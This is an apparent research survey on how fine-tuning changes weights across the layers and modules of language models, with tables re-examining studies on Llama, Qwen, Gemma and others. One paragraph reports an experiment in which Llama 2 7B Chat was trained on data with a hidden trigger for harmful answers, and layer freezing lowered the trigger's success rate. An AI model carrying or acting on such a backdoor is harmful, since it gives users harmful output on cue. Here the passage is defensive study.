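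These are Frobenius norms over the four attention matrices, not divided by the size of the original weights. If the attention weights in the last layer were about twice as large as in the early layers, this division would remove the rise.

Even taken at face value, the profile shows a good deal of change in the first half of the model. Suppose the first 20 layers each changed by 0.05 and the change then rose linearly to 0.10 at the final layer. The first half would account for about 30% of the total squared change, and the final layer for about 6%. Ranking the layers would put the final layer first but would not show how much of the change is in the other layers.

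The changes were also tiny. Each attention matrix in OLMo 2 13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, so a norm of 0.10 over four of them corresponds to a typical change of about 0.00001 per weight. If the original weights were typically around 0.02, the relative change in the last layer was about 0.0005. Released instruction-tuned models usually differ from their base models by at least ten times as much, as the next set of measurements shows, so a profile from such light training may not apply to them.

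The paper also compares changes in weights with changes in activations. Across the layers of the 13B model, weight change had a correlation of −0.79 with activation similarity, so layers whose weights changed more also tended to have activations that changed more. But two quantities that both change steadily with depth will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. In the 32B model, a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same texts stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 of 64, then dropped to about 0.94 at the end. The activations therefore changed mostly in the last few layers, whereas the weight change in the 13B model was already increasing from the middle. The paper did not use its own profile of change across layers to decide which layers to train, because training the middle ones worked better in its experiments.

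### Eight instruction-tuned models

Wang makes the broadest comparison of released models, covering eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the relative change of each layer, averaged over its modules. The last column divides the highest value in each range by the lowest, using the rounded values.

| Base model | Layers | Range across layers | Average | Highest ÷ lowest |
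|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.004–0.01 | 0.006 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.011 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.015 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.045 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.045 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.049 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.110 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.156 | 1.4 |

Of the eight profiles, Mistral's varies most in relative terms. Its most changed layer moved about 2.5 times as far as its least changed one, a larger ratio than in OLMo 2 13B. Wang describes the Mistral and Qwen profiles as uniformly low, and they look almost flat on a chart scaled to fit Llama-3.2-1B. The published ranges don't identify Mistral's most and least changed layers, so they neither support nor contradict the late-layer pattern.

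The averages are uncertain because Wang's appendix gives different values for what the caption describes as the same quantity: 0.016 for Mistral, 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B. The appendix values reverse the order of Mistral and Qwen2.5-3B, but the large gap between those two models and Llama-3.2-1B appears in both sets.

Wang found that the first and last layers of Llama-3.2-1B changed most. The same two layers stood out when Wang gradually blended each layer's weights back into those of the base model. This only partly fits the late-layer pattern, because the first layer also ranks near the top.

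Gemma-2-2B is harder to interpret because only one of the two measures shows the late-layer pattern. Relative change peaks in layers 5 to 14 (counting from 0), at 0.057 to 0.064, and falls to 0.022 towards the end. The change measured by cosine similarity, 1 − c, fits the pattern well, rising almost steadily with depth from an average of 0.00071 in layers 0 to 11 to 0.00113 in layers 12 to 25.

Relative change and cosine can rank layers differently when training scales the weights up or down, but a matrix whose cosine with its original is c must have a relative change of at least √(1 − c²), whatever happens to its norm. When 1 − c is 0.00113, that minimum is about 0.048. Averaging over modules can lower it, but only to about 0.03, because no module in Gemma's later layers has a cosine below 0.9974. The reported relative change of 0.022 is still too small. Wang may have used a different formula,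 such as one that divides by the sum of the two norms and gives a result about half as large. That would roughly account for the late layers but not for the peak in the middle, where doubling the reported values would make them even harder to reconcile with the higher cosines. Until someone recalculates both measures from the released weights, the Gemma results are weak evidence for either side.

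### Why some models changed more than others

The average change varies far more between models than the change varies between layers within any one model. Wang suggests several reasons, including size, since the smallest Qwen model changed three to four times as much as the larger ones. Wang also contrasts Mistral, which relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, with the Llama 3.2 models, which had more training on human preferences. But these models also differ in architecture, data and developer, and eight pairs of checkpoints are too few to separate the effects.

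Models that changed more also tended to gain more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation 0.82). Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained five to nine points, while Mistral and the larger Qwen models gained nothing or lost a little. These results don't measure how much each model learned, because instruction tuning aims mainly at following requests. MMLU doesn't test that behaviour, and a small change in the weights could alter it considerably. Wang makes the same point and adds that each MMLU score has an error of about 1.2 points.

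Another comparison looks at successive generations of the same family.

| Family | Earlier release | Relative change | Later release | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma-1-2B, February 2024 | 0.610 | Gemma-2-2B, June 2024 | 0.049 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.1, September 2023 | 0.140 | Mistral-7B-v0.3, May 2024 | 0.006 |
| Llama | Llama-2-7B, July 2023 | 0.052 | Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 0.045 |

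Wang interprets the first two rows as a sign that developers had moved towards gentler post-training, but notes that Llama barely changed. The evidence for a trend is thin because each family contributes only two releases, both Gemma models date from 2024, and the base models changed between generations along with the training. The values for the Llama 3.2 models then went back up to 0.110 and 0.156. Because so much changed at once, the table can't show whether developers used fewer steps, a lower learning rate or different data.

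The figure for the first Gemma model also weakens Wang's broader claim that ordinary post-training leaves the cosine above 0.99. If the norms stayed about the same, a relative change of 0.610 implies a cosine of roughly 0.81, much closer to the cosines for models that went through continued pretraining than to those for any of the eight pairs in the main comparison. Such a large gap would also be a good reason to check that the instruct model descends from the released base.

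### Continued pretraining moves the weights much further

The Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math models are Qwen2.5 base models trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics. Wang compares four of these models, each with the base model of the same size. The last column below gives the relative change each cosine would imply if training had left the norms unchanged.

| Model | Cosine with base | Reported relative change | Implied relative change |
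|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.77 |
| Coder-3B | 0.752 | 0.305 | 0.70 |
| Coder-7B | 0.637 | 0.831 | 0.85 |
| Math-1.5B | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.97 |

Wang reports relative changes of 0.30 to 0.47 in the text, but the table also includes a value of 0.831. The other three values in the table are a little under half of what the cosines imply. If they were calculated with a different formula, the apparent gap between Coder-7B and the smaller Coder models is mostly an artefact. By cosine, Math-1.5B changed most.

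The implied relative change is between 0.70 and 0.97 for all four models, so the weight difference is almost as large as the original weights. By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a relative change of 0.015, more than 50 times smaller than Coder-7B's.

Wang reports only averages over all layers for these models, so the results can't be compared layer by layer with those for the instruct models. However, blending was hardest at the first layer in both 1.5B models, which is some reason to doubt that the important changes are all near the output. The blending test doesn't show whether the early layers also changed the most, but the released checkpoints could be used to find out.

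### Does the ranking stay the same during training?

All the profiles so far compare a model before and after training, so they can't show whether the same layers changed most throughout. One layer might change quickly at first and then settle, while another changes mostly later.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, tracked layers step by step for a practical reason. Long training runs often crash, so developers regularly save the whole model, which takes time and storage. LayerCheck saves a layer only once it has changed enough since its last save. At each step it calculates

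mean|W(t) − W(t−1)| / mean|W(t−1)|

for every layer, where W(t) stands for the layer's weights after step t. It adds these values up and saves the layer when the total passes a threshold, normally 0.001 and scaled to the learning rate. The total for that layer then returns to zero.

Sun and colleagues mapped the running totals for Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, embedding, final normalisation and output head across training steps. The map has a wave-like pattern because the layers reach the threshold at different times. They take this as evidence that layers change unevenly, which makes their system, LayerCheck, efficient. In one run of 1,692 steps, LayerCheck saved 319 layer states, compared with 52,452 if it had saved everything at every step.

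The waves are weaker evidence about the ranking than they appear. Most layers reached the threshold about once every 200 steps, which suggests that they were changing at similar speeds. If one layer takes 190 steps and another takes 210, the first reaches the threshold for the tenth time at step 1,900, and the second reaches it for the ninth time at step 1,890. The times at which they reach it drift apart and then almost line up again, so the map shows a wave even though the first layer is about 10% faster throughout. The clearest exceptions were outside the layers. The embedding and the normalisation weights tended to change more slowly, and the normalisation weights at one stage went about 1,000 steps without a save.

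LayerCheck also adds up the length of every step, whichever way the weights move, rather than measuring the difference between the starting and final weights. A weight that goes up by 0.00001 and back down again adds twice that amount to the total but ends where it began. A layer whose weights move back and forth could therefore rank first in LayerCheck and last in a comparison of the two endpoints. To find out whether a ranking by weight difference is stable, a researcher would have to subtract the base model's weights from those of each intermediate checkpoint and compare the resulting rankings.

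Pretraining offers more checkpoints for such a test. Each of EleutherAI's Pythia language models comes with 154, from the random starting weights to the finished model. Researchers who have examined these checkpoints describe most weights as changing smoothly. This makes it safer to compare checkpoints that are some distance apart, because less is likely to happen unseen between them, but the ranking of layers can still change gradually. The ranking could also depend on the starting checkpoint, because a weight difference measured from the random start includes everything the model has learned so far, while one between two late checkpoints covers only late training.

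The best indirect evidence that the order of the layers stays stable as training gets longer comes from BERT. Radiya-Dixit and Wang fine-tuned it on eight tasks, training for between 234 and 36,816 steps. The distance from the base model grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, but they saw similar patterns across layers on all the tasks. If the order depended heavily on the length of training, a 157-fold difference should have changed it. However, the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, and BERT's fine-tuning was short by current standards.

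### How general is the late-layer pattern?

For activations, the pattern has held in most of the models and tasks tested, though where the change begins varies somewhat. For weights, the answer depends on the measure. Late layers moved furthest in BERT and OLMo 2 13B by total distance, which ignores the size of the original weights, but BERT's late layers changed least by angle. In the small orbit-prediction model from *The Observer Effect in World Models*, however, the deeper layers changed most even in relative terms.

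Released instruct models offer little support for a general rule. Of Wang's eight pairs, Llama-3.2-1B has a peak at both ends, Gemma-2-2B gives conflicting results, and the other six have no reported peak. Some of those six may well also change most near the output, but the evidence for expecting this in a new model comes mainly from studies of activations and one profile of OLMo 2's attention matrices.

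Depth also appears to matter less than the choice of model. Within each of Wang's pairs, the most changed layer changed at most about three times as much as the least changed one, even on the lowest figures for Gemma. Between pairs, the average change differs by a factor of 26, or 17 on the appendix's figures. Relative to their original weights, the least changed layer of Llama-3.2-1B changed at least ten times as much as the most changed layer of Mistral-7B-v0.3.

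## Do different training datasets change different layers?

The instruct models compared so far differ in both base model and training data, so we can't tell from them how much of a depth profile comes from the data. To find out, researchers have to fine-tune the same model on different datasets. Bandarkar and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that training on mathematics mainly changes the second half of the model, while training on a new language mainly changes the layers at both ends. Two other groups also trained each of their models on several datasets, but found that much the same parts mattered whichever dataset they used.

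### Mathematics compared with four languages

Bandarkar and colleagues wanted to improve a model's mathematics in languages that have little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on math word problems in English and others on general instructions in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese. The language data covered tasks such as translation and question answering but no mathematics. Each run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples. For each dataset, they tried many training settings and kept the three best checkpoints, which they call "experts".

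The maps of changed rows use different thresholds for Japanese and mathematics, so readers can compare their shapes but not the amounts of change. According to the paper's description of the maps, language training mostly changed attention, notably in the first and last couple of layers. Mathematics training left the first 16 layers largely unchanged and altered both attention and the MLP in the second half.

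The numbers behind the maps support only part of this description. The table gives the share of rows above the threshold for six experts, with layers numbered from 0.

| Expert | Value projection, layer 0 | Value projection, layer 11 | Value projection, layer 24 | Up projection, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 29.2% |
| Mathematics 2 | 5.2% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 8.3% |
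| Swahili | 67.6% | 1.6% | 78.0% | 0.5% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% | 0.1% |
| Telugu | 35.4% | 39.6% | 86.5% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 57.3% | 51.5% | 90.5% | 0.3% |

Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because each row uses a single threshold. The clearest difference is in layer 0, at the input end. In the language experts, the value projection there changed at least 40% as widely as in layer 24, and sometimes nearly as widely, but it hardly changed in the mathematics experts.

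The six maps look much more alike in the late layers. In all of them, more than 40% of the value projection's rows passed the threshold in every layer from 23 to 31. Language training therefore changed many layers besides the first and last couple, and mathematics training changed many of the same ones.

The two kinds of training also appear to affect the MLP differently, since its up projection in layer 24 changed noticeably only in the mathematics experts. This is less certain because the threshold for the Japanese map was nearly twice as high, and a higher threshold hides more of the small changes.

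The language experts also differ from one another. The value projections in the middle of the model changed in the Telugu and Bengali experts but barely changed in the Swahili and Japanese ones. The Swahili, Telugu and Bengali runs in the table used the same learning rate, batch size and schedule, so those settings can't explain why Swahili differs from the other two. The data may well be the cause, but with one map per language, the cause could also be the random seed or the length of the run.

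The comparison between mathematics and language is less well controlled. The mathematics runs used batches of 4 and a learning rate that fell steadily, while the language runs in the table used batches of 8 and held the learning rate constant for most of training. The maximum text length also differed. The peak learning rate, at least, probably does not explain the contrast in layer 0, because it was the same for the second mathematics expert and the Japanese expert.

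### Undoing some of the changes

Bandarkar and colleagues next tried to remove the parts of the mathematics update that the model didn't need. They first restored the original values of the rows that had changed least. To keep the full improvement in mathematics, they had to leave 70% to 80% of the parameters updated, so many small changes seem to have mattered, at least in combination.

Removing changes by location worked better. When the researchers returned the first five and last two layers to their original weights, the mathematics experts kept their improved scores. This is surprising because the last two layers changed more than any others in both published mathematics maps, if we average the seven matrices in each layer.

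This result led to a method called layer swapping. The merged model takes its first three to five layers, and up to two of its last layers, from a language expert. The other layers come from a mathematics expert, except for optional "transition" layers that average the two experts' weights. Bandarkar and colleagues found no significant benefit from the transition layers, perhaps because the experts' weights had changed little from their shared base model.

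They tested the merged models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The table gives average scores in percent. "Averaged weights" is a standard method that merges the two experts by averaging their weights throughout the model.

| Language | Original model | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Averaged weights | Layer swapping, default | Layer swapping, best setting |
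|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Layer swapping clearly helped in Swahili and Telugu. In Bengali it roughly matched the mathematics expert, and in Japanese it did worse. The abstract reports an average improvement of 10%, but on these averages the best setting's relative improvement over the mathematics expert is only about 5%. The best setting's scores are also somewhat inflated, because it was chosen by its test score, which favours lucky results.

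For Swahili, training on both datasets together gave an average of 32.1%, almost the same as layer swapping, although the best swapped model reached 37.2% and the best jointly trained model only 32.8%. The merged models show that layers from separate experts can work together, but showing that these particular layers hold the two skills would require comparing them with other choices of layers.

### Later tests of the same idea

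Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, made part of that comparison using four already instruction-tuned models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Training on English mathematics raised the average score on the English problems from 78.4% to 80.1%. Resetting the first six and last two layers to their earlier weights left the score at 80.0%. Resetting the middle layers instead, while keeping the changes in the first eight and last four, lowered it to 78.9%.

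This result agrees in direction with the earlier study, but the differences are small. Across 1,000 answers (four models, 250 problems each), training added about 17 correct answers. The choice of layers to reset accounted for about 11. Bandarkar and Peng point out that such heavily trained models had little room to improve.

Layer swapping also scored slightly higher in the target languages, averaging 21.5% across Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, compared with 19.0% for the original models and 20.4% for models trained on mixed data. Freezing the unneeded layers during training worked slightly less well than training all the layers and resetting the unneeded ones later. Changes to those layers may therefore have helped the other layers learn, even though the finished model can do without them.

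In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) tested whether the pattern extends to continued pretraining. They trained Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on 25 billion tokens of text in 32 languages. Its translation improved greatly, but its reading comprehension got worse. They then reset six layers at a time to their original weights.

| Layers returned to original weights | Change in reading comprehension (points) | Change in translation score (chrF) |
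|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |

The chrF score measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. The late layers mattered a great deal for translation but hardly at all for reading comprehension, although both results come from the same model and training data. Whether the language changes seem to be in the late layers therefore depends on which language task is tested.

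The effect of restoring layers also depends on the language. Restoring layers 5 to 10 raised scores for translation into English from the Slavic, Germanic, Romance and Austronesian languages tested, but lowered them by 5.2 points for the Indic ones. Each language group's result is an average over only two languages. Ahuja and Blevins warn against applying layer-wise findings about reasoning to other tasks, and their results support this.

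### Evidence that the dataset matters little

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. What they call a layer is a single weight matrix, so their method ranks 225 of them in a 32-layer model. They named the method ILA. It first fine-tunes the model until the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, stops changing much. It then fixes each matrix's weight difference and learns how much of it to keep:

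W_i = W_i(base) + σ(s_i) ΔW_i

The function σ turns the score s_i into a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 removes the change in matrix i, and a value near 1 keeps it. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to minimize the loss, so a high score means the change is useful for the training task, whatever its size.

Shi and colleagues applied ILA to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training them separately on three instruction datasets. LIMA has 1,000 carefully chosen examples, No Robots has 10,000 written by people, and Alpaca-GPT4 has 52,000 written by GPT-4. They took the top 75% of matrices from each run and measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of matrices in both sets by the number in at least one.

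| Runs compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Different datasets, same model | 0.89–0.93 |
| Different random seeds, same dataset | 0.91–0.92 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning, same dataset | 0.80–0.86 |
| Different starting values for the scores | 0.78–0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.66–0.75 |

These figures overstate the agreement between datasets because each set contains most of the model. Two random sets of 75% would share about 56% of all the matrices and together cover about 94%, which gives an overlap of 0.60. The lowest possible overlap is 0.50. The datasets still agree more than chance would produce. At an overlap of 0.90, two runs agree on about 84% of the matrices they leave out, compared with 25% for random choices.

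Changing the dataset changed which matrices were selected about as much as changing the random seed did, so the dataset had no clear effect in this experiment. Changing the starting values of the scores, which have nothing to do with what the model learned, had a larger effect.

However, Shi and colleagues describe the seeds as seeds for the mask, the set of scores that ILA learns. If they reused the same fine-tuned model each time, the test measures how much the search for important matrices varies, but not how much training runs differ.

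The three datasets are also similar, since they all train a model to answer general requests like an assistant, mostly in English. Shi and colleagues compared two reasoning datasets as well, LIMO and s1.1, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got an overlap of 0.86. But both have about 1,000 problems or fewer with long worked solutions, and both include solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The paper doesn't compare reasoning data with instruction data on the same model, which would be a much harder test.

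### Predicting the important layers before training

If the important layers hardly depend on the dataset, it should be possible to find them before choosing a dataset. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this using the model's activations before the new fine-tuning.

They ran a set of texts through the model and recorded the last token's vector after each layer. They then compared each layer with its neighbours using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same texts in a similar way. If X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per text and each column's average subtracted, then

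CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

A value of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. Liu and colleagues averaged the values for the two layers on either side. A low average means that the arrangement of activations changes quickly at that point in the model. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this happened mostly between layers 8 and 14, whichever dataset the texts came from.

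To test the prediction, they fine-tuned five chat and instruct models on each of five datasets, including school mathematics, yes-or-no questions and general instructions. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced five consecutive layers with their versions from before fine-tuning and measured the loss on test examples. If the loss rose sharply, they called the middle one of the five layers "critical".

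The order of the layers was similar across datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the rank correlation between two datasets averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Across models, this average ranged from 0.61 for Phi-3 Mini to 0.87 for Llama 2 13B Chat. The layers with low CKA also tended to be the critical ones. The rank correlation between CKA and loss was negative in all 25 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from −0.51 to −0.97.

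The prediction failed for the Llama 2 7B base model, where the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. This seriously limits the method, since many fine-tuning runs start from a base model. The method may work only after earlier instruction tuning has shaped the layers.

The high correlations also partly reflect how the test works. Neighbouring groups share four of their five layers, so the loss changes smoothly with depth, and a 32-layer model contains at most six groups that don't overlap. The relationship held with groups of three layers but was weaker, at −0.70 and −0.64 on the two datasets tested.

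Liu and colleagues describe the critical layers as those that fine-tuning modifies most, but they measured the effect of removing the modifications. A layer's weights could change only slightly, and restoring them could still raise the loss sharply. They do show that it matters which layers are frozen during training. When they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on data containing a hidden trigger for harmful answers, the trigger worked in 35.0% of tests. Freezing five layers with high CKA reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing five with low CKA reduced it to 9.0%.

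### Do the two sides conflict?

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bandarkar and colleagues measured the size of the changes and found the strongest contrast between English mathematics and instructions in other languages. Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured the effect of removing changes, using almost entirely English data. Quite possibly, a new language requires extra changes near the input, while most English datasets affect a given model in much the same places.

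Liu and colleagues' method is also poorly suited to detecting the contrast in the layer-swapping maps. It always groups the first two layers with layers 2, 3 and 4, which would dilute an effect limited to the input end. Their results are still evidence against a broad split between mathematics and other English tasks, because one of their five datasets was school mathematics.

Some evidence suggests that the dataset also has little effect on the size of changes. BERT's weights changed in similar patterns across layers on the eight tasks that Radiya-Dixit and Wang studied. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports a correlation of about 1.0 between the changes from continued pretraining and those from SFT. But that figure compares the Frobenius norms of the changes across 435 components, and the embedding and output head changed most. Large matrices tend to have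 large norms whatever the data, so the correlation could be close to 1 even if the two stages changed different layers.

Two datasets can also produce the same pattern of large and small changes across layers while moving the weights in different directions. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) found cosine similarities close to zero between the weight differences of models whose post-training data barely overlapped. The weight differences of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shared training data, were noticeably similar. The size of the change in each layer may therefore depend mostly on the model, while its direction depends more on the data.

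Tasks may also differ in how much training they need. *Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024) examined activations for more than 60 language tasks and found that pretrained models already encode some of them, while others benefit greatly from instruction tuning. If one dataset teaches something new and another mainly repeats what the model already encodes, the two could change the weights by different amounts overall, even if the ranking of layers is the same.

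### How to test for an effect of the dataset

Even two training runs on the same data give slightly different depth profiles, because the order of the examples is random. A difference between datasets is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the differences between runs on one dataset. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) makes this comparison for a measure of bias in activations, using a Llama model fine-tuned on two datasets with three random seeds each. The two datasets' averages differed by 0.38, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.013 for one and 0.024 for the other. The difference is at least 15 times either standard deviation, so the seed can't plausibly explain it.

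The same test would work for weights:

1. Train one base model on datasets A and B, using several random seeds for each. Keep the learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps the same.
2. Calculate the relative change r_l of every layer l in each run, with the same formula and no threshold.
3. Divide by the total to get each layer's share, p_l = r_l / Σ r_l, so that a run which moved further overall doesn't look different for that reason alone.
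4. Measure the distance between two runs as d = ½ Σ |p_l − q_l|, where p and q are their shares. This is the fraction of one profile that would have to move to other layers to match the other profile.
5. Compare the average distance between runs on different datasets with the average distance between runs on the same dataset.

Three seeds per dataset are not quite enough to distinguish an effect of the dataset from luck. There are only 10 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the division by dataset would show the largest difference one time in ten by luck. With four seeds per dataset there are 35 ways, which reduces the chance to about 3%.

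Researchers also often tune hyperparameters separately for each dataset, as Bandarkar and colleagues did, so the settings differ along with the data. It would be fairer to train on both datasets with each of several settings and check whether the datasets change different layers every time. It would also help to compare two English datasets that differ as much as mathematics and translation exercises do, since existing studies have mostly not tested this.

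The two published mathematics maps allow a rough check of how much training settings alone change the pattern, because those runs used the same data with different learning rates. For the key projection, the share of rows that changed in layer 0 is 5% of the share in the last layer in the first mathematics expert, 39% in the second and 59% in the Telugu expert. The second mathematics expert is therefore closer to the Telugu one than to the other run on its own dataset. For the value projection, the same ratio is 2% and 8% in the two mathematics experts and about 40% or higher in all four language experts. The difference between the mathematics and language experts in the early value projections is larger than the variation between the two mathematics runs, but the difference in the keys may come largely from the training settings.

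## Does the most changed matrix inside a layer hold the new ability?

Researchers can also rank the modules inside each layer by how much they change. Shao and Wu did this for models trained to reason and concluded that the attention output projection is mainly responsible for reasoning. They based this idea on the size of the module's change, then tested it in several experiments. The evidence that the module changed a great deal is good, but the experiments don't establish whether it holds the ability to reason.

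### How far the output projection moved

Shao and Wu compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with versions that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. They calculated the norm of the weight difference for each module in each layer. The output projection changed most in every model except the 1.5B, where it changed second most. In the 14B and 32B models, it changed at least twice as much as any other module.

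Matrix size can't explain this result. Each MLP matrix has 2.7 times as many entries as the output projection in the 14B model and 5.4 times as many in the 32B model. A typical entry of the output projection therefore moved at least 3.3 times as far as a typical MLP entry in the 14B model and at least 4.6 times as far in the 32B model.

He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found the same exception with a different measure. They divided each matrix's singular values after training by those of the base model. The ratios were nearly constant within a module, so training had scaled almost all of the module's directions by about the same factor. The table gives the average factors.

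| Base model | Output projection, R1 distillation | Other six modules, R1 distillation | Output projection, instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A matrix whose norm grows by 40% must have a relative change of at least 0.40, so this growth probably accounts for much of the output projection's lead. The growth appears in all four distillations and in none of the instruct models. But DeepSeek made all four distillations and all the reasoning models that Shao and Wu measured, so the growth could come from something particular to DeepSeek's training setup. Measuring reasoning models from other developers would help rule this out.

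### The two peaks

Shao and Wu also plotted the relative changes of individual weights in each module. For most modules the plot has a single peak at zero, but the output projection's plot has two peaks, which they take as further evidence that it has a distinct role.

The enlargement alone would produce one peak rather than two, because multiplying every weight by 1.4 gives every weight a relative change of 0.4. Two peaks could appear if every weight moved up or down by a similar amount, regardless of its original value, because few weights would then have a relative change near zero. The plot's limits might also contribute. A weight that more than doubles or changes sign has a relative change outside the range of −1 to 1, and if the plot counts such weights at the ends of the range, they could form a peak of their own. Neither explanation involves reasoning, so the shape is weak evidence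 about the module's role.

### Other studies put other modules first

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, where Mistral 7B learned to rate conversations with or without written explanations, the query projection usually differed most instead. It ranked first in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and rating task, and the gate and up projections ranked first in three each. The output projection never ranked above third. It has the same shape as the query projection in this model, so size can't explain the gap between them.

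The two rankings don't contradict each other, because one compares a base model with its descendant and the other compares two descendants, but they show that the most changed module depends on which checkpoints are compared. The link to reasoning is also uncertain in the Mistral study, because training on shuffled words from the explanations still gave better ratings than training without explanations. Some of the difference in the query projection might come from training on longer text, regardless of its content.

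### Moving one module into the base model

To test the output projection directly, Shao and Wu copied it from the 1.5B distillation into every layer of the base model and left the other weights unchanged. They did the same with the query, key and value projections together, and separately with the MLP. They tested each resulting model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Score | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
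|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Base with new output projection | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Base with new query, key and value projections | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Base with new MLP | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| R1 distillation | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

Any improvement is surprising, since nobody had trained the mixtures' parts to work together, but the gain is only four problems. Even if the mixture solved the base model's two problems and four more, all four differences would favour it by chance about one time in 16. The result also depended on the interface. Shao and Wu used plain text completion because the mixtures often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies through the software's chat interface, which they suspect came from misread system prompts.

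The failures of the other two mixtures are weak evidence about where the ability is. With the new MLP, the model repeated phrases about walking speeds until the text became meaningless. This shows that the new MLP doesn't work with the old attention weights, but it could still hold much of what the model learned from distillation.

In the 7B model, moving the output projection did not notably improve performance on difficult mathematics, although it did no harm and still made the answers longer. Shao and Wu attribute this to the normalisation weights, which differ more between the base model and the distilled model at larger sizes. They tried moving those weights along with the output projection, but the resulting model still didn't reason well. They think the new normalisation weights probably didn't suit the rest of the base model. This may be right, but they didn't test it separately,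 and a simpler possibility is that the output projection isn't enough on its own. The only clear success is therefore in the smallest model, where the output projection wasn't the most changed module.

### Disabling modules

Shao and Wu also propose that the other modules are mainly responsible for conversation. They set one type of module at a time to zero in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, and gave the model an ordinary request. It still replied sensibly when the value or output projections were zeroed, but produced nonsense when any of the other five types was.

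This experiment doesn't support such a division. When the output projection is zero, attention adds nothing to the residual stream, so the query and key projections in those layers have no effect either. The model could still hold a conversation, so it evidently didn't need those projections for that. Setting only the query or key projection to zero is more harmful because attention then spreads evenly over all earlier tokens and adds the wrong information. The experiment also can't show that the output projection is needed for reasoning, because the damaged models were tested only on conversation.

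### Training only the output projection

After the failure at 7B, Shao and Wu tried training selected modules from the start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K, 1,000 problems with detailed solutions, and froze different parts of the model in each run. Every run also trained the normalisation weights, the embedding and the output head, because training failed to converge without the last two. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

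| What they trained | Weights trained (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embedding and head | 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| Embedding, head and output projection | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| Embedding, head and all attention | 5.6 | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| All weights | 32.8 | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

Adding the output projection clearly helped, and on AIME it matched training the whole model. Training was also more than three times as fast. This result is useful to developers short of computing power, even if the theory behind it is wrong.

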